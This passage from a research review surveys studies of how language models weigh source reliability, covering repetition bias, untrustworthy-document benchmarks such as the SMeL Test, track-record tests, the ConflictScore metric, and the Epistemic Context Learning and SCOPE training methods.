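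The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the reference scores, so they were wrong for many sites but roughly followed the reference ranking. This is close to the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found when they asked models only for ratings. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models applied their judgements only partly, even when instructed to use them. Source discernment in these trials, measured against the reference scores, was 0.089.

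The 0.46 probably overstates how strongly the models' ratings of sites drove their updates. The models saw a site's number before they rated the site, so an absurd number could have lowered both the rating and the update, even if the model had no opinion of the site. The other figures support this. If ratings matched the reference scores at 0.41 and drove updates at 0.46, source discernment should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, which is twice the measured value. Part of the shortfall may arise because the 0.41 compares whole sites, and individual ratings are presumably noisier.

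### Whether a named source is only hearsay

A sceptic could argue that a sensible model should give little weight to any source named in a prompt. A user who says what Reuters reported may have misquoted it or made it up, and most of the numbers in the experiment were false.

Doubt of this kind should make updates smaller, but not equal. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. Suppose also that half of all attributions are fabricated, and that claims with fabricated attributions are right 50% of the time. A claim credited to the first source is then right 70% of the time, and a claim credited to the second 55% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the sources' weights fall from 2.20 and 0.41 to 0.85 and 0.20, so the better source should still count about four times as much as the other.

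Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection directly on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. They repeated 2,000 trials per model with two new prompts. In one, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this number. In the other, they presented the number as a search result.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| The site said so | 0.029 | 0.023 |
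| The model verified it | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Search result | 0.034 | 0.002 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. At this sample size, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the check could have missed a small improvement, but it rules out a large one for these two models. Hearsay therefore doesn't explain why they ignored reliability. However, the search result was only a name and a number, and a real page would give a model more information.

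### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Models do respond to sources when the differences between them are more obvious. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers credited the tables to four types of invented source: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. The models could not have learned about these subjects or sources in training, so they could only use the type of source to choose between the tables.

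The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

A model might give answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a newspaper backs A and a social media account backs B. Its preference for the newspaper would then be 15 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

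All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. The overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the preference for popular sites in Learn2Discern. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models mostly gave the same ranking more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons their stated preference was the opposite of their behaviour.

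Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. A model can tell from the name of an invented government agency what kind of source it is, but it has to know about two news sites to tell the good one from the poor one. Learn2Discern also makes the model weigh a source against its own memory, while the models in the other study had only the two tables to go on.

A model can prefer institutions without trusting each source in proportion to its reliability. Schuster and colleagues point out that institutions can be captured. Waight and colleagues studied articles from Chinese state media, which a model following this ranking might put near the top.

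The preference was also fragile. When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the account's version. The repetition shifted their preference by 30 percentage points on average, and by 34 points when the two identical tables came from different accounts. But when the researchers put both accounts' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

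Repeating one account's table adds no evidence, so the repetition should have had no effect. Two accounts that agree do add some evidence, but under the logarithmic rule it takes six independent sources that are each right 60% of the time to outweigh one that is right 90% of the time.

A web search could easily produce the same situation with Wikipedia. If it returns the corrected article and two mirrors of the old version, the prompt contains the old claim twice and the correction once. Deduplicating the search results would remove only the closest copies.

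Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model, Gemma 3 4B, to ignore repetition. They kept a frozen copy of it as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat),

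where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The second term rewards the student for answering a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repeat. The first term keeps the student's other answers from drifting.

Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table against a government one from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 21.5 of the 29.6 points of its original preference for the government's table. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals, so the remedy carried over to types of source it hadn't covered. The researchers tested it on one small model, with short tables and a choice of two answers. The remedy also reduced the difference that separate tables made when two accounts agreed, and a model that learns to ignore repetition too thoroughly could ignore real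 corroboration.

### Wikipedia against Reddit, 4chan and fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* uses whole documents that GPT-4o wrote in the styles of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and an anonymous conspiracy theorist. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and each has a matching web address. In every task, the prompt includes an instruction to disregard untrustworthy documents.

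The first task gives a model a question, one untrustworthy document that answers it, and 15 irrelevant pages. The model should decline to answer. GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, repeated the untrustworthy document's answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it repeated 37% of the answers from 4chan and 71% of those from fan fiction.

In the second task, a reliable document and a weaker one give different figures, and the model has to answer with the reliable one's. In the third, the model writes a summary from two such documents and should leave out a fact that appears only in the weaker one. These are the failure rates when the reliable document was in Wikipedia's style:

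| Weaker source | Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Question | 26% | 29% | 3% | 4% |
| Reddit | Summary | 72% | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| 4chan | Question | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| 4chan | Summary | 28% | 11% | 30% | 50% |
| Fan fiction | Question | 26% | 16% | 2% | 3% |
| Fan fiction | Summary | 42% | 25% | 39% | 53% |

Models that reason before answering did much better on direct questions. GPT-4o treated the three reliable sources about equally. When each was paired with Reddit, it failed 28% of the time with *Britannica*, 34% with the *New York Times* and 26% with Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed far more with Wikipedia than with *Britannica* (8%) or the *New York Times* (13%). But Gemini often answered "I don't know", which counts as a failure, so it may have been treating Wikipedia and Reddit as closer in quality rather than accepting Reddit's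 claims.

All the models could correctly say which sources were better when asked separately, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to apply its own judgement in one summary. It noted in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that only the fan fiction had mentioned.

The summary results for Reddit are harder to interpret because the benchmark classes Reddit as potentially trustworthy and the extra fact in the Reddit document contradicted nothing. A careful writer might include such a fact and say where it came from, which the test would count as a failure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the documents are imitations, so the results don't show how current models treat a real Wikipedia page. The test also assumes that Wikipedia is right. Nobody seems to have tested how models weigh a disputed Wikipedia article against a better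 source.

### Whether a record in one field carries over to another

A model that trusts Wikipedia because of its articles on chemistry might wrongly extend that trust to its articles on massacres. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tests whether models extend trust in this way, using two invented villagers, Oren and Teo, who forecast the level of a river every week. The prompt lists 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10.

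The model then rates the truth of new claims from 0 to 100. Some are further river forecasts. Others explain local events and come in matched pairs, with one natural cause and one spiritual. For example, a summer fever might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. The table shows how many points higher a model rated a claim when the better forecaster backed it than when the worse one did.

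| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The first column can be compared with calibrated trust. If a forecast is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, a model should put it at about 90% when it comes from the better forecaster and 50% when it comes from the worse one, a difference of 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 came close to this difference, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 gave the record less than half the weight it deserved. So models can use a track record, at least when the prompt makes it hard to miss. They may have more trouble recalling and applying what they know about a real news site.

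Five of the six models also trusted the better river forecaster more on natural causes, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 did so without discounting the forecasting record, although skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what caused a fever. None trusted the better forecaster much more on spiritual causes, partly because models start out giving spiritual claims almost no chance of being true, so an endorsement changes their estimate little. When the prompt described a village where spirits exist and asked the model to answer as a resident, the gap between natural and spiritual causes disappeared in Qwen3.5 but remained in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.

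A forecaster's explanation of his success also affected the models' answers. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, his advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points, although his record was the same.

The test used only eight pairs of explanations, all set in one village, and never gave the true causes, so we can't say exactly how much a source's record on one subject should have counted on another. But the results suggest that models limit a source's authority to a range of subjects, though that range can be broad.

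### Answers that should report a disagreement

When two passages from Wikipedia contradict each other, knowing the source doesn't help a model choose between them, so a careful answer would give both versions. *WikiContradict* (2024) collected 253 contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had spotted, and paired the conflicting passages with questions that bring out the conflict. The models of the time often failed to identify the contradictions or handle them properly.

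Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether answers do this. Their method uses a language model to break an answer into separate claims and check each one against every document the answer was based on. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first of two scores is the share of claims in conflict. The second uses, for each claim,

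contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents),

and averages this over all the claims. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a report makes four claims. Three documents support the first claim and one contradicts it, one document supports the second claim and one contradicts it, and no document contradicts the other two. The first score is 2/4, or 0.5. The second score is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.19.

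A writer can lower the scores by acknowledging the disagreement, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. For example, "everyone should be vaccinated" conflicts with a page about severe allergies, but documents on both sides support "most people should be vaccinated, except some with severe allergies."

Liu and colleagues had three models write reports on controversial subjects from documents that disagreed. About half of the claims in the reports were in conflict, and instructions to hedge hardly changed this share. For GPT-5.4 Mini, it went from 0.513 to 0.504, and to 0.502 with more detailed instructions. For Qwen3 32B, the detailed instructions raised it from 0.539 to 0.558. The scoring may partly explain these results, because it can split a sentence such as "A reports one figure and B reports another" into two claims, each contradicted by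 the other's document, even though the sentence describes the disagreement correctly.

The scores are more useful as feedback. The researchers had four models answer questions about common misconceptions using ten web pages, then told them which claims were in conflict and let them answer again:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt urging care with evidence | Second answer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
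| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Where the method had detected a conflict, feedback turned less than 4% of correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong ones. But the comparison did not include models that answered a second time without feedback, so some of the gain could come from answering twice. The method is also slow because it checks every claim against every document. Processing 2,293 test items took about six hours.

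A bigger limitation is that the method treats all documents as equally reliable. Having GPT-OSS 20B first assess the pages' trustworthiness raised its accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.2%. Unless sources were weighted, a model that minimised these scores would hedge whenever any page disagreed. Its answer about homeopathy would then resemble the early Wikipedia articles that Steinsson classed as teaching the controversy. The second score also counts documents, so copies of one page could make a fringe objection look like a serious division of opinion.

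### Prompts that ask about the source first

The simplest remedy is Learn2Discern's prompt that makes a model rate the source before it answers. It adds only a little text for each source and significantly raised source discernment to 0.089, which is still very low. A more elaborate prompt to treat the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but it made models change their answers too much and give up correct ones more often.

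Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that asking a model first to decide whether its original answer was correct made it keep more correct answers, and that asking it to reason step by step improved its handling of true and false claims. They recommend adding such instructions to search assistants because doing so takes little effort. No single prompt fixed every problem, and a developer who wants a model to stand by correct answers may need a different prompt from one who wants it to defer to good sources.

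*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes assessing sources a separate step. The sources are other AI models, called peers, that answer the same maths or coding problems. The model receives its peers' answers to five earlier problems, then their answers to a new one. In the first experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong.

Ordinary training taught models very little about which peer to trust. The researchers swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% when it could read the peers' reasoning, though a model that relied on the record should have done much worse. Ignoring the record is partly reasonable, because good reasoning on the current problem is better evidence than a good record. But when both peers were wrong and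 gave only their final answers, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, while a copy trained to work alone solved 64.9%.

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task in two. The model first sees only the history and writes a short profile of each peer's reliability. It then gets the profile, the new problem and the peers' answers, but not the history. Because the model writes the profile before it sees the current answers, a persuasive answer can't influence the profile. Even without training, this method raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on coding problems from 50.0% to 75.7% when peers gave only their answers. The researchers then trained models with an extra reward for naming the reliable peer. A trained model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 30 billion that had no access to the history, and leading models came close to 100%.

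The method takes two steps for every answer, and someone must label the reliable peer for training. The method also needs a list of the source's earlier claims. An assistant has no such list for an unfamiliar website, and someone would have to build one for Wikipedia subject by subject. Where a list exists, writing the profile first would prevent the claim from influencing the rating, which could happen with Learn2Discern's rating prompt.

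### Training a model to resist bad context without ignoring good context

Developers can also train a model to resist misleading text, but a model that learns to ignore everything in its prompt would pass a test made up only of misleading text. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built a benchmark called MIST to catch this. It contains 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added context, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right answer, and with irrelevant text. The main measure is

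questions right alone but wrong with the misleading hint / questions right alone.

If a model answers 900 questions correctly on its own and a misleading hint makes it get 90 of those wrong, it scores 10%. Even strong recent models were vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.9% and ByteDance's Seed 1.8 scored 39.7%, while GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% without a hint to 86.1% with a misleading one.

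The training method, SCOPE, starts from cases in which a misleading hint led a model to a wrong answer. It pairs each wrong answer with a correct one and trains the model to prefer the correct one, using a standard technique, direct preference optimisation. Each pair appears equally often with all four kinds of context. This balance is important because Llama 3.2 3B, when trained only on misleading hints, resisted them slightly better, but its accuracy with correct hints fell sharply.

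| Model | Misled, before SCOPE | Misled, after SCOPE | Gain in accuracy with misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 35.0% | 16.3% | 18.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.5% | 20.6% | 8.7 points |

Accuracy didn't fall in any of the other three conditions. The method requires a round of fine-tuning and a carefully matched dataset. The evidence comes from two small models with one training run each.

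SCOPE also teaches a narrower skill than deciding which sources to trust. The preferred answer is the same in all four contexts and usually comes from the model's own correct attempt without any hint, so the model can succeed by sticking to what it can work out alone. Training never requires it to accept an unfamiliar fact from a good source and reject the same fact from a bad one, which a search assistant has to do when it reads about an obscure town or a recent war. A version of MIST could test this ability by using questions that models can't answer alone and changing only the source of each claim.
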